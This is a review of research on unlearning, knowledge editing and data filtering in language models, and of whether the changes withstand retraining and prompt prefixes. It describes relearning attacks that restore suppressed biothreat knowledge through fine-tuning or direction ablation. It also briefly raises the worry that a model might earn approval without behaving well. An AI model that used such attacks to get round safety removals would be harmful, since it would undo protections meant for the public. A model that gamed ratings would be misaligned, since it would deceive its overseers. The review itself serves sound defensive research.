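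They do not report using LoRA for the unlearning or the retraining, so their result is about unlearning by fine-tuning in general. Others have reached similar conclusions. The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) describes an attack that restored most of an RMU model's hazardous abilities by fine-tuning it on as few as 10 unrelated examples. Another attack removed certain directions from the model's activations, much as Arditi and colleagues did to disable refusals. It raised accuracy on the WMDP biology questions to 64.7%, compared with 64.4% before unlearning.

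Newer methods resist some attacks better. In *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026), a 7-billion-parameter model answered 26% of the WMDP biology questions correctly after NPO, a standard unlearning method. Retraining on 60 examples raised this to 63%, while a hardened version reached only 36% after the same retraining. An attack with 60 examples is fairly weak, however. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026) tested several well-known unlearning methods on Llama-3-8B-Instruct with full fine-tuning on about 1,000 questions. None prevented relearning once the researchers had tried enough learning rates.

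### Unlearning with LoRA

Developers can also use LoRA as the constraint, by training adapters to remove knowledge. *LUNE* (2025) describes a method that trains adapters on negative examples, and suggests that the low rank helps keep the edit narrow. The method matched or beat strong alternatives, including on reworded prompts, but rewording a prompt is a much weaker attack than retraining the model.

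*BLADE* (2026) tests another low-rank method. On a small set of invented facts, the method scored 0.97 overall, while the next best of eight methods scored 0.83. Both methods did badly when the researchers then fine-tuned the models on the forget set. This teaches the models the same facts they are later tested on, so some of the apparent recovery may be new learning. Deeb and Roger avoid this problem by testing on facts left out of the fine-tuning.

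Low rank does not seem to be what makes the knowledge recoverable. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) divides a model's activations into components, ordered by how much the activations vary along each one. Unlearning mostly changed the largest components, and retraining mostly restored the same ones. This pattern held for four unlearning methods, both with full fine-tuning and with LoRA at ranks 8, 16, 32 and 64. The comparison shows where the changes and the recovery occurred, so LoRA and full fine-tuning could still differ in how much knowledge returns.

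LoRA is also an effective tool for the attacker. In *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026), researchers unlearned facts with full fine-tuning, then retrained the models with either full fine-tuning or LoRA. LoRA recovered the facts faster and more completely. Sentences with a similar structure to the forgotten ones also aided recovery more than sentences on the same topic, so an attacker may not need texts about the dangerous subject.

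*LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) also uses LoRA for the attack, training rank-16 adapters on 50 documents from the forget set. The adapters are applied to the same matrices that the unlearning changed. Every model faces the same attack at a single strength, so the results can be used to rank unlearning methods but don't show how well any of them would resist a stronger attack.

### Training only the layers that look up a fact

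The commenter expected edits based on a model's internal mechanisms to hold up better than LoRA in the worst case. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (Guo, Syed and colleagues, 2024) tested a related idea by comparing edits to selected layers with fine-tuning of the whole model, using Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B. Its main dataset lists 1,567 athletes and which of three sports each one plays.

Earlier interpretability research had suggested that models recall such a fact in two stages. First, some early layers look up the sport and add it to the activations for the athlete's name. Later parts of the model then extract the sport and turn it into an answer. An edit that disables only the extraction leaves the sport in the activations, so a differently worded question might still elicit it. Guo and colleagues therefore wanted to change the lookup.

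To find which layers add information about the sport, the researchers trained probes, simple classifiers that try to predict the sport from the activations after each layer. If probe accuracy rises sharply across several layers, those layers are probably adding the information. This happened in layers 2 to 7 of Gemma-7B and layers 2 to 8 of the other two models. Within those layers, they chose the MLPs, the parts that process each token separately.

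Probes work here because there are only three possible answers. For more varied facts, the researchers used path patching, which corrupts the signal passing between two parts of a model and measures how much the answer changes. They first found the parts that directly affect the answer and then the MLPs that supply those parts with information.

They then fine-tuned only the weights in the model's lookup MLPs, using a loss that combined forgetting the chosen facts, keeping the other facts and predicting ordinary text. Unlike in LoRA, each weight matrix could change at full rank. For one set of facts, the lookup MLPs contained 1.13 billion weights, so the edit could be very large even though it was confined to a few layers.

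The table shows the percentage of correct answers after attempts to make the models forget every basketball player. Causal tracing is another way of choosing which parts to train, based on how strongly each one affects the model's output.

| Weights trained | Basketball, usual wording | Basketball, multiple choice | Other athletes | General knowledge (MMLU) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup MLPs | 0.2 | 11.0 | 99.5 | 61.3 |
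| All weights | 0.0 | 19.6 | 98.5 | 59.5 |
| All MLPs | 0.0 | 27.9 | 99.4 | 60.6 |
| Parts chosen by causal tracing | 20.1 | 84.9 | 99.8 | 61.1 |

With the usual wording, unrestricted fine-tuning worked as well as the lookup edit. The lookup edit did better on multiple-choice questions and caused slightly less damage elsewhere. But both methods scored below the 25% expected from guessing among the four options. Because "basketball" was the right answer to every question, a model could score zero by never choosing it, without losing anything it knew about individual players. The poor result for causal tracing is easier to interpret. Choosing which parts of the model to edit by their effect on the output gave a much less robust edit than training the whole model.

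Guo and colleagues found stronger evidence in an experiment on individual athletes. They edited models to give the wrong sport for 16 or 64 athletes, so avoiding a single answer would not be enough to succeed. Only the lookup edits carried over well to multiple-choice questions, where they produced the new answer over 40% more often than the other methods.

The researchers then ran the retraining test on these athletes, teaching the models the true sports of half of them and asking about the rest. They retrained with rank-512 LoRA adapters on all the linear layers, so LoRA was used here to test the edits, not to constrain the model. Retraining recovered up to 63% of the forgotten information after edits chosen by causal tracing, but only about 20% after lookup edits.

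However, this does not show that lookup edits resist retraining better than ordinary fine-tuning. Lookup edits still did best in the full comparison in the appendix, but Guo and colleagues describe both unrestricted fine-tuning and edits to randomly chosen parts as "competitive". The test was also small, since half of 16 or 64 athletes is only 8 or 32 facts, and retraining lasted 20 steps. Deeb and Roger recovered much more after ordinary fine-tuning, using more facts and a search over learning rates. On the more varied facts in Guo and colleagues' tests, no more than 7% returned under any method, so the attack was probably too weak to reveal differences between the methods.

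The probe results support the idea behind the method somewhat better. After edits chosen by causal tracing, probes could still recover almost all of the original sports from the early layers, so the knowledge was clearly still there. They recovered the least after lookup edits, although in Gemma-2-9B they recovered about as little after unrestricted fine-tuning.

### Suppressing SAE features with LoRA

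Researchers can also use SAEs to choose what to change, by looking for features that are active on the unwanted subject and suppressing them. Many methods suppress the features only while the model is running, which makes them as easy to bypass as steering. *CRISP* (Ashuach, Arad and colleagues, 2025) instead uses LoRA to train the suppression into the weights.

CRISP first runs the model on a set of unwanted text and a set of harmless text, such as abstracts about virology research and abstracts about general biology. It counts the tokens on which each feature is active in each set and keeps the features with the largest difference. It then adds up each feature's activation over each set and drops any feature whose total on the unwanted text is less than three times its total on the harmless text. For example, a feature with totals of 1,800 and 300 has a ratio of 6 and would stay, while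 a punctuation feature with totals of 5,000 and 4,500 would be dropped.

The training loss has three parts:

loss = α × (activation of the chosen features on unwanted text) + β × (change in the model's activations on harmless text) + γ × (the same change on 20 sample sentences)

The first part also penalises the average activation of all features. The sample sentences are harmless explanations of topics such as vaccines, meant to keep the model's writing on related subjects coherent. The best runs used adapters of rank 4 or 8.

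The next table gives the virology results for Llama-3.1-8B. The first three columns of figures are percentages of correct answers, and a language model rated fluency from 0 to 2.

| Method | Removed subject | Related harmless biology | General knowledge (MMLU) | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.3 | 76.8 | 61.2 | 1.24 |
| ELM | 41.4 | 62.2 | 55.3 | 0.25 |
| RMU | 34.5 | 67.8 | 59.5 | 0.56 |
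| CRISP | 30.9 | 74.1 | 60.3 | 0.77 |

CRISP removed the most knowledge and did the least damage. ELM, which trains a model to respond as if it were not an expert on the subject, also uses LoRA adapters, so low rank alone can't explain ELM's poor result. What the adapters learn to change seems to matter more, although the two methods differ in several ways. On forgetting the Harry Potter books, however, RMU had a better overall score than CRISP on Llama-3.1-8B, at 58.0 against 53.8.

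The chosen features were not always easy to interpret. In Gemma-2-2B, two features selected for virology had labels about flowers and financial crises. The first was also active on text about viruses copying themselves, and the second on text about poisonings and terrorist attacks. Either the labels were incomplete or each feature mixed several concepts. If a feature mixes concepts, suppressing it could also affect harmless subjects.

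Ashuach and colleagues did not test CRISP against retraining, and they leave resistance to adversarial extraction for future work. Good scores before retraining are not enough to predict whether knowledge will stay suppressed. RMU lowered virology accuracy almost as much as CRISP did, but Deeb and Roger found that retraining recovers most of the knowledge RMU suppresses. CRISP also shows that LoRA and interpretability-based editing can be combined, since interpretability can select the target and LoRA can make the change.

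### Leaving the knowledge out of pretraining

A developer can avoid leaving hidden knowledge in a model by never teaching the model that knowledge. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on text from which they had removed material related to biological threats. A program flagged every document containing at least two terms from a list. In the stricter version, they removed all flagged documents, about 8.4% of the pretraining text. In the other version, they used a small classifier to identify and keep harmless documents among those flagged in the last stage of training. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing used for training and did not noticeably harm the models' other abilities.

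O'Brien and colleagues then tried to teach the models the missing material, using up to 10,000 training steps and 305 million tokens of relevant scientific text. They ran two attacks with full fine-tuning and two with LoRA. The filtered models remained substantially resistant throughout, whereas earlier safeguards added after pretraining had consistently failed within several hundred steps.

One safeguard in their comparison, a version of circuit breakers, was trained with LoRA adapters on six layers. Half of the attacks also used LoRA. Before any retraining, circuit breakers suppressed the knowledge slightly better than filtering did on multiple-choice questions. But they quickly stopped working even when the researchers fine-tuned the model on ordinary Wikipedia text, which had no effect on the filtered models' biological knowledge. This is direct evidence that retraining easily reverses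 at least one LoRA constraint. The researchers did not train circuit breakers without LoRA, so a version trained with full fine-tuning might have been just as fragile.

This kind of knowledge is difficult to measure. Always picking the longest answer on the WMDP biology test gives 46% accuracy, so O'Brien and colleagues used versions on which such shortcuts are less effective.

The filtered models could still use dangerous information that appeared in the prompt, for instance from a search tool. Adding circuit breakers made this harder, but no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning together with information in the prompt. Partial filtering, such as OpenAI's for gpt-oss, may achieve little.

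### Knowledge in removable modules

Filtering removes knowledge for everyone, including vaccine researchers who need it. A developer could train a separate filtered model for each group of users, but that would be very expensive. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe et al., 2026) proposes GRAM, a method for training a single model with removable parts. Most of the researchers are from AE Studio, and two are from Anthropic.

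GRAM adds a small module for each sensitive subject to every layer of the model. The output of the MLP part of a layer is

h_out = E₁(h) + m₂E₂(h) + m₃E₃(h) + …

E₁ is the shared core and the other E's are the modules. Each m is 1 if the developer switches the corresponding module on and 0 if not. When the model trains on virology text, the virology module is on and always updates, while the core updates only sometimes. Most virology-specific knowledge therefore ends up in the module, which the developer can switch off or delete before releasing the weights.

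Roland and colleagues compared GRAM with filtering, an unlearning method called MaxEnt, and a different use of LoRA. In this "LoRA branch", they trained a base model without the sensitive subjects and then trained a separate adapter on each subject. Because the adapter holds the knowledge, subtracting it imposes a constraint, whereas subtracting an adapter usually undoes one. If the developer keeps the adapter private, attackers have nothing to recover from the base model.

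The researchers measured how well each model predicted text, compared with an ordinary model trained on everything. A score of 0.85 means the model did as well as the ordinary one had after 85% of its training. The first experiment used a 26-million-parameter model and children's stories, with four story topics standing in for sensitive subjects. In the attack, the researchers retrained each model for 75 steps on 128 passages from each removed topic.

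| Method | Other topics | Removed topics, before retraining | Removed topics, after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering | 0.961 | 0.780 | 0.870 |
| GRAM | 0.938 | 0.766 | 0.855 |
| LoRA branch | 0.841 | 0.692 | 0.774 |
| Branch with full fine-tuning | 0.874 | 0.722 | 0.806 |
| Unlearning (MaxEnt) | 0.961 | 0.840 | 0.983 |

The filtered models had never seen the removed topics, so their increase from 0.780 to 0.870 shows how much a model can learn from the attack itself. GRAM improved by about the same amount. The unlearned model recovered almost completely, which suggests that it had kept most of the knowledge. The LoRA branch had the lowest score after retraining, but it was also worse on the other topics, so its low score is partly due to its being a weaker model.

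In a more realistic experiment, Roland and colleagues trained models with 800 million parameters on virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language as separate subjects. GRAM and the LoRA branch both came close to filtering and resisted retraining about equally well. Retraining again undid most of the unlearning. In models with up to 5 billion parameters, both modular methods stayed close to filtering.

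They also separated the effect of low rank from that of the training method. In models with 100 million parameters, they built GRAM's modules as LoRA adapters and the branch's adapters as small MLPs. The results depended on how they trained the modules and hardly at all on whether the modules were LoRA adapters or MLPs. In this setting, a low-rank module held knowledge about as well as an ordinary one of the same size.

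Adding several LoRA adapters to the base model at once generally made it worse, while GRAM modules worked well together. GRAM also worked better with incomplete labels. When the researchers removed half the labels from the training text, GRAM scored 0.60 on the removed subjects. Filtering and the LoRA branch both scored 0.85, because they treated unlabelled text as harmless and learned from it. Labels for real pretraining data would probably have many gaps, so GRAM's tolerance of missing labels could be an important advantage.

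The retraining attack on the larger models used only about 0.5 million tokens per subject, while O'Brien and colleagues used around 600 times as many. Roland and colleagues expect a stronger attack to recover some of the knowledge, as it would even with data filtering. They have not tested whether the separation survives the training that turns a model into an assistant. Subjects that overlap heavily with useful knowledge may be impossible to separate cleanly.

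GRAM has to be part of pretraining, so it can't be used on existing models. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) describes a method for trained mixture-of-experts models, which send each token to a few of their many subnetworks, called experts. The method adds new experts, trains them on the hazardous subject, and lets that knowledge fade from the original ones. The developer then deletes the new experts before release. Some hazardous knowledge remains in the rest of the model, so the method applies RMU lightly to suppress it. Retraining may recover this remaining knowledge, since RMU tends to hide knowledge without removing it.

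## Edited facts under later fine-tuning and attack prompts

GRAM and similar methods remove a whole subject from a model. Knowledge editing replaces a single fact, such as the city where a landmark stands, and is meant to leave everything else unchanged. The best-known editing methods came out of interpretability research and start with a search for the layers that recall the fact. They change the weights permanently, so researchers can test whether further training reverses the edit and whether some prompts defeat it, the two weaknesses that the commenter saw in LoRA.

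### How ROME rewrites one fact

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) introduced ROME (Rank-One Model Editing) in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. They first used causal tracing to find where GPT-2 XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, recalls facts. For example, the model completes "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle". They saved the model's activations on this prompt, then ran it again with random noise on the tokens of "Space Needle", which usually makes the model's answer wrong. They repeated the noisy run many times, each time restoring the saved activations at one token and layer. If restoring the activations at one such position brings back "Seattle", that position carries information about the fact.

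Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring layer 15 at the last token of the subject's name recovered 8.7 of those points, mostly through the MLPs. Meng and colleagues concluded that MLPs in the middle layers retrieve facts about a subject when the model processes the end of the subject's name.

ROME treats one weight matrix W in such an MLP as a table. The activations that represent the subject are the key k, and the matrix returns a value v = Wk, which holds what the layer recalls about that subject. To move the Space Needle to Paris, ROME needs a key k\* and a new value v\*. It gets the key by averaging the subject's activations after 50 short random texts. It finds the value by gradient descent, looking for activations that make "Paris" likely without changing how the model completes "Space Needle is a".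 The new matrix is then

Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

Λ is the difference between the desired value, v\*, and the current one, scaled so that Ŵk\* equals v\*. The researchers estimated C, the sum of kkᵀ over the layer's other keys, from Wikipedia text. Multiplying by C⁻¹ turns the update away from directions common among those keys.

Suppose W is the 2 by 2 identity matrix, which returns every key unchanged. The Space Needle's key is (1, 0) and another landmark's key is (1, 1). If C is computed from both keys, its rows are (2, 1) and (1, 1), and C⁻¹k\* is (1, −1). To change the Space Needle's value from (1, 0) to (0, 1), Λ must be (−1, 1).

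| | First row | Second row |
|---|---|---|
| W | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| Update Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ | −1, 1 | 1, −1 |
| Ŵ | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |

The new matrix swaps the two coordinates, so it turns (1, 0) into (0, 1) and still returns (1, 1) for the other landmark. Without C, the same edit would have changed the other landmark's value to (0, 2). But a real layer handles far more keys than it has dimensions, so no update can leave all their values unchanged. If a third landmark had the key (0, 1), the formula would shift the values of both other landmarks by half as much as the edited one.

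ROME's update, like a rank-one LoRA adapter, is a column vector times a row vector. LoRA learns both vectors from examples, while ROME calculates the row vector from the subject's key.

Meng and colleagues tested ROME on CounterFact, their dataset of false statements for a model to adopt. After each edit, GPT-2 XL preferred the new answer to the old one in 100% of cases with the original prompt wording and 96.4% with paraphrases. It still preferred the right answer for 75.4% of prompts about similar subjects, compared with 78.1% before editing. Fine-tuning a single layer also reached 100% with the original wording, but the model then preferred the right answer for only 40.4% of prompts about similar subjects.

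However, an edit works in only one direction. A model edited to place the Space Needle in Paris may still name it when asked for Seattle's landmark, because that question doesn't produce the edited key.

### Editing thousands of facts

ROME edits one fact at a time. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, extended it to thousands with a method called MEMIT. They put all the new keys into a matrix K₁ and the corresponding errors in the current values into a matrix R. The update for one layer is

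Δ = RK₁ᵀ(C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹

C₀ plays the same role as C but includes a weight that sets how strongly the method protects old facts. MEMIT spreads the change over several layers (layers 3 to 8 in GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model). The rank of each update can be as high as the number of edited facts, limited by the dimensions of the matrix.

The researchers edited 10,000 facts in GPT-J using zsRE, a set of questions with true answers. The unedited model answered 26.4% correctly, and the edited model answered 96.7% correctly. Applying ROME 10,000 times in a row lowered the score to 21.0%, while ordinary fine-tuning raised it to 69.6%.

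*AlphaEdit* (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) restricts the update to directions in which the keys of 100,000 other facts have almost no component, which leaves the values for those facts almost unchanged. After 2,000 sequential edits to Llama 3 8B, the new answer was more likely than the old one in 98.9% of cases with AlphaEdit and 65.7% with MEMIT.

Subtracting the weight change reverses any of these edits. The method that Horwitz and colleagues used to recover base weights from several LoRA models should also work on copies of a model with different ROME edits, because each edit has rank one. It would be harder to use against a MEMIT update that covers thousands of facts.

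### Does locating a fact show where to edit it?

The success of these edits seems to confirm that causal tracing finds the right place to edit. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested this fact by fact. It traced 652 facts in GPT-J, edited each one at nine layers, and measured how far each edit raised the probability of the new answer as a share of the largest possible increase. For example, an edit that raised the probability from 0.20 to 0.80 would score 0.6/0.8 = 0.75.

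Edits did not work better at layers where tracing found more information about the fact, which is evidence against using tracing to decide where to edit. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%. At layer 6, where ROME is usually applied in this model, the correlation between tracing results and edit success was slightly negative (−0.13). Many facts appeared to be stored in layers that ROME and MEMIT never edit.

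Edits scored above 96% on average at every tested layer except the last, so much of that 94.7% probably reflects how poorly edits worked in the last layer. But the results were similar for GPT-2 XL and for other measures of success, including performance on paraphrased prompts. Hase and colleagues also tried other tasks, such as erasing or strengthening a fact, and three other editing methods, but tracing never explained more than an additional 3.2% of the variation.

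They suggest this happens because a model builds up information about a subject over many layers, so a strong edit at one layer can override what the others contribute. An edit can therefore succeed without changing the place where the model stores the fact. This weakens the main reason to expect good worst-case performance from such edits, because the old fact may still be stored and another prompt could elicit it.

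Other evidence suggests that location matters. Meng and colleagues found that ROME edits generalised best in the middle layers, where tracing effects are also strongest on average. In the tests of MEMIT, edits to late layers with little causal effect did considerably worse. These averages are compatible with the results of Hase and colleagues, because tracing could identify a good range of layers for a model without showing which layer is best for a particular fact. How researchers locate a fact may matter too. In later work on unlearning, Guo and colleagues found that edits to the layers that look up a fact carried over to new question formats much better than edits chosen by causal tracing. Hase and colleagues tested only short factual prompts on models with up to 6 billion parameters, and they expect interpretability to help editing in at least some cases.

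### Edits after further fine-tuning

Developers often fine-tune a model for a new task after editing it. In *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Your Edits?*, Cheng, Youssef and colleagues (2025) tested whether edits made with MEMIT and AlphaEdit survive this. They edited 100, 1,000 or 10,000 facts from zsRE or CounterFact in GPT-2 XL, GPT-J, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. They then fine-tuned the models on 170,000 common-sense questions unrelated to the edits, using full fine-tuning, rank-8 LoRA, or DoRA, a variant of LoRA that trains the size and direction of the weights separately.

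The table shows the percentage of correct answers for 1,000 edited facts from zsRE.

| Model and method | Before editing | After editing | Then LoRA | Then DoRA | Then full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, MEMIT | 32.8 | 77.9 | 43.5 | 45.2 | 81.2 |
| GPT-2 XL, AlphaEdit | 32.8 | 93.1 | 54.5 | 55.1 | 24.7 |
| GPT-J, MEMIT | 23.5 | 99.1 | 84.5 | 85.3 | 98.7 |
| GPT-J, AlphaEdit | 23.5 | 99.3 | 84.7 | 81.7 | 99.0 |
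| Llama 2, MEMIT | 45.6 | 51.4 | 46.5 | 46.0 | 10.2 |
| Llama 2, AlphaEdit | 45.6 | 93.2 | 50.5 | 51.5 | 24.4 |

Across these three models and all three numbers of edits, success rates on zsRE fell by an average of roughly 30% of their value after LoRA or DoRA and 38% after full fine-tuning. These averages understate the loss of edits, because a model can answer some zsRE questions without any editing. After LoRA, Llama 2 scored 50.5% with AlphaEdit and 46.9% without it, a gap of 3.6 points, compared with 47.6 points before LoRA. AlphaEdit therefore kept about 7% of its lead over the unedited model on Llama 2, 36% on GPT-2 XL and 81% on GPT-J.

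Full fine-tuning had much less consistent effects. It left nearly all the edits in GPT-J intact but pushed both Llama 2 versions well below the unedited model's original score. An unedited Llama 2 also fell to 22.7% after full fine-tuning, so most of that drop was general forgetting rather than removal of the edits. Some rows in the paper's tables repeat numbers from other rows, so small differences are unreliable.

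Cheng and colleagues' results don't closely match their claim that edits last better in larger models. The average loss on zsRE was 15.9% for GPT-J, 39.9% for the slightly larger Llama 2, and 40.8% for GPT-2 XL, the smallest of the three.

They also report that AlphaEdit's edits are more fragile than MEMIT's. This is clearest on Llama 2 with 100 edits, where LoRA lowered MEMIT's score from 86.0% to 76.3% and AlphaEdit's from 93.3% to 58.0%. They suggest that AlphaEdit protects other facts by placing its changes in directions the model hardly uses, where later training can easily disturb them.

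They also found that tuning only the edited layers removes more edits than tuning all layers. The evidence is doubtful, because the comparison is labelled Llama 2 but its figures for tuning all layers match those for GPT-2 XL elsewhere in the paper. Llama 2's own figures suggest that the choice of layers makes little difference. For 1,000 AlphaEdit edits on CounterFact, success was 52.4% after LoRA on all layers and 56.9% after DoRA. It was 57.8% after tuning only the edited layers and 60.3% after tuning only the other layers.

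When an edit disappeared, the old fact did not always return. One edit changed the engraver Laurent Cars's workplace from Paris to Philadelphia, and after fine-tuning the model answered "London". Edits to common words, such as "English" or "piano", tended to last longer than edits to rare ones. Fine-tuning also moved the activations in a direction nearly at right angles to the edit, so it seems to have disrupted the edits without specifically reversing them.

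The fine-tuning in this experiment was not meant to restore the old facts, and an attacker who trained the model on some of them would probably recover more, as in the retraining tests on unlearned models. Cheng and colleagues did not teach the same facts with LoRA and then repeat the fine-tuning, so their results don't show whether edits last longer than LoRA training. They do show that locating a fact before editing it does not by itself protect the edit from ordinary later training.

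### Prompts that bring back the old fact

An edit can also fail without any later change to the weights. Xie, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing*, used ROME to change a model's answer to "The President of the United States is" from Joe Biden to Donald Trump. The edited model gave the new answer to that prompt, but it answered "Joe Biden" again when they put the question "Is Joe Biden the President of the U.S.?" before the prompt. They call this superficial editing.

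The study tested seven editing methods on three models with three kinds of prefix: a Wikipedia summary about the old answer, the old answer repeated, and a question like the one about Biden. The table shows the percentage of cases in which the old answer returned in Llama 3 8B. With the ordinary prompt, the model gave the new answer every time after editing with any of the four methods shown.

| Method | Wikipedia summary | Repetition | Question |
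|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 49.5 | 30.7 | 29.1 |
| ROME | 55.0 | 61.7 | 38.4 |
| MEMIT | 52.8 | 40.2 | 37.2 |
| AlphaEdit | 72.5 | 68.2 | 34.5 |

Xie and colleagues built the test set from cases that had already shown the problem, so these figures do not estimate how often edits fail in general. The comparison between methods is more useful. With every kind of prefix, models edited by ordinary fine-tuning returned to the old answer less often than models edited with the interpretability-based methods ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit. But fine-tuning also did far more damage to other facts, preserving only 34% to 52% of the model's answers on unrelated prompts, compared with 83% to 92% for the other three. It may therefore have suppressed the old answer partly by accident. Xie and colleagues did not test LoRA.

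To find out how the old answer returns, the researchers copied activations from runs with a prefix into runs without one. In the early layers, the prefix weakened the new answer at the last token of the subject's name, where ROME and MEMIT make their changes. In later layers, it caused some attention heads (the parts of a layer that carry information from one token to another) to add the old answer at the last token of the prompt, which the model uses to predict the next word.

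In Llama 3 8B edited with ROME, they identified six such heads in layers 23 to 31, including two in the last layer. When they switched off the heads that most strongly promoted the old answer, its average probability fell from 57.2% to 35.6%, while that of the new answer rose from 16.5% to 20.7%. Across three models and two editing methods, the old answer's probability fell by 16 to 25 percentage points. The heads therefore explain only part of the problem.

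The researchers then used SVD to split each head's output matrix into pieces and removed the 10% that contributed most to the old answer. This lowered the old answer's probability from 61.4% to 48.6%. They found similar heads in models that had supposedly unlearned a fact.

ROME and MEMIT change MLPs in early or middle layers and leave these heads unchanged, so they miss at least one route to the old answer. Xie and colleagues suggest changing the later attention layers too, but have not tested this. All three kinds of prefix refer to the old answer, so the heads may partly be copying it from the prompt instead of recalling it from the weights. The edit fails in either case. Nobody had to search for these prefixes, so a systematic search for bad prompts would probably find more failures.

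### LoRA as the baseline for edits

Two 2026 papers compare editing methods directly with LoRA or a variant of it, with different results. In *CounterMoral*, Ripa and Davies (2026) edited moral judgements in GPT-2 XL, in experiments run in 2024. One edit made the model describe cheating on an exam as a sign of "creativity" instead of "dishonesty". Their main test has 300 edits for each of four ethical theories. The table gives the share of prompts for which the new judgement was the model's top answer.

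| Method | Original wording | Action reworded | Verb reworded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning of one layer | 0.63 | 0.16 | 0.18 |
| ROME | 1.00 | 0.27 | 0.79 |
| LoRA | 1.00 | 0.86 | 0.93 |

LoRA generalised much better than ROME, especially when the action was described in different words. Ripa and Davies point out that ROME takes its key from the words of the action, so "committing academic dishonesty" does not produce the key for "cheating on an exam". They also suggest that moral judgements may be more spread out in a model than facts, which would put ROME at a disadvantage. For similar actions that the edit was not meant to affect, both methods changed the probabilities by less than 0.001 on average, although the researchers consider this test limited.

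The comparison had the opposite result for facts. In *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models*, Ren, Song and colleagues (2026) tested AdaLoRA, a version of LoRA that gives some matrices a higher rank than others. They edited facts from zsRE in an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model, had it write full answers, and used another language model to judge them. This is harder than the usual test, which often checks only the next few words. SCR, in the last row, looks up the new fact in a separate store and adds it to the prompt, without changing the model.

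| Method | One edit | One edit, reworded question | Many edits in sequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| AdaLoRA | 18 | 15 | 0 |
| ROME | 36 | 42 | 1 |
| AlphaEdit | 43 | 24 | 46 |
| SCR | 85 | 84 | 90 |

In these results, ROME and AlphaEdit both beat AdaLoRA for single edits, but only AlphaEdit still worked after many edits. AdaLoRA was applied here to one fact after another, which is not how developers normally use LoRA. Training one adapter on all the facts together would be a fairer baseline.

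Repeated editing also damaged the model's reasoning. Accuracy on mathematics fell by an average of 2.74 points after 10 edits with ROME, and was close to zero after 100. AlphaEdit left accuracy close to the original level even after 100 edits. But on questions that required the model to draw a conclusion from the new fact, AlphaEdit scored only 7.6% after many edits, compared with 45.3% for SCR.

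Ren and colleagues suggest that the damage occurs because a model's activations vary a great deal in some directions and hardly at all in others. They measure an edit's effect along a direction as

relative change = |c| / s

where c is the shift that the edit causes along that direction and s is the typical size of the activations there. A shift of 0.1 is only 1% of a typical value of 10, but ten times a typical value of 0.01. Repeated edits can therefore distort the weak directions badly even if each edit is small. In their tests, larger relative changes went with less reliable edits for MEMIT, with a rank correlation of −0.96, but not significantly for AlphaEdit. The theory does not depend on how a method chooses its update, so it could apply to LoRA as well.

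Reasoning models had a further problem that resembles superficial editing. An edit could make the model begin with the right answer, but it often generated the outdated fact again during its reasoning and returned to it. This happened without an attacker supplying a prefix.

SCR avoids most of these problems because it does not change the model's weights, although retrieval makes answers slower. It suits a company that hosts its own model and wants to keep its facts current. But as with steering, anyone running their own copy of the model can skip the retrieval step.

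## Removing an unwanted cue with sparse feature circuits

To edit a fact, a developer has to know which fact to change and what the new answer should be. Developers who want a model to ignore something often know less. Suppose a classifier is trained to tell professors from nurses, and every professor in its training biographies is a man and every nurse is a woman. The classifier might learn about the professions or only about gender, and it would do well on similar biographies either way. Researchers have used this problem to test sparse feature circuits, the method the commenter compared with LoRA in 2024.

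### Why training cannot choose between two cues

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, took their biographies from a public dataset called Bias in Bios. Their training set contained only male professors and female nurses. The test set had equal numbers of men and women in each profession. Training makes this loss small:

loss = average over training biographies of − log p(correct profession | biography)

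A classifier that uses only profession and one that uses only gender give the same answers on the training set.

| Biography | In the training set? | Answer based on profession | Answer based on gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Male professor | Yes | Professor | Professor |
| Female nurse | Yes | Nurse | Nurse |
| Female professor | No | Professor | Nurse |
| Male nurse | No | Nurse | Professor |

If the two classifiers are equally confident, they have the same loss, because the average leaves out the biographies in the last two rows, the only ones that could distinguish them. Training will tend to produce a classifier that uses whichever cue is easier to learn.

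LoRA doesn't avoid this problem, because it minimises the same loss as full fine-tuning. Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*, describe it in terms of gradients, the directions in which training examples push the weights. They assume that each example's gradient has two parts:

gᵢ = gᵢ(task) + gᵢ(cue)

The LoRA update is roughly proportional to the sum of these gradients. If every example contains both the task and the cue, the sum reflects both, and training provides no signal for which one to leave out.

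Marks and colleagues' first classifier, which used activations from the very small model Pythia-70M, relied mostly on gender. On the test set, its answers matched the person's profession 61.9% of the time and their gender 87.4% of the time. These figures imply that the classifier followed gender in about three quarters of the cases where the two conflicted.

A developer who has biographies of female professors and male nurses can train on them, and the same kind of classifier reached 93.0% accuracy with balanced training data. The problem is harder when no such examples exist. Marks and colleagues are concerned about capable models trained on human ratings, where behaving well and only winning approval might earn the same reward throughout training.

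### Tracing a behaviour to features

Their method looks for the cue inside the model. It uses SAEs to rewrite the activations x at each stage of the model as a sum of features and a remainder:

x = f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + … + b + ε

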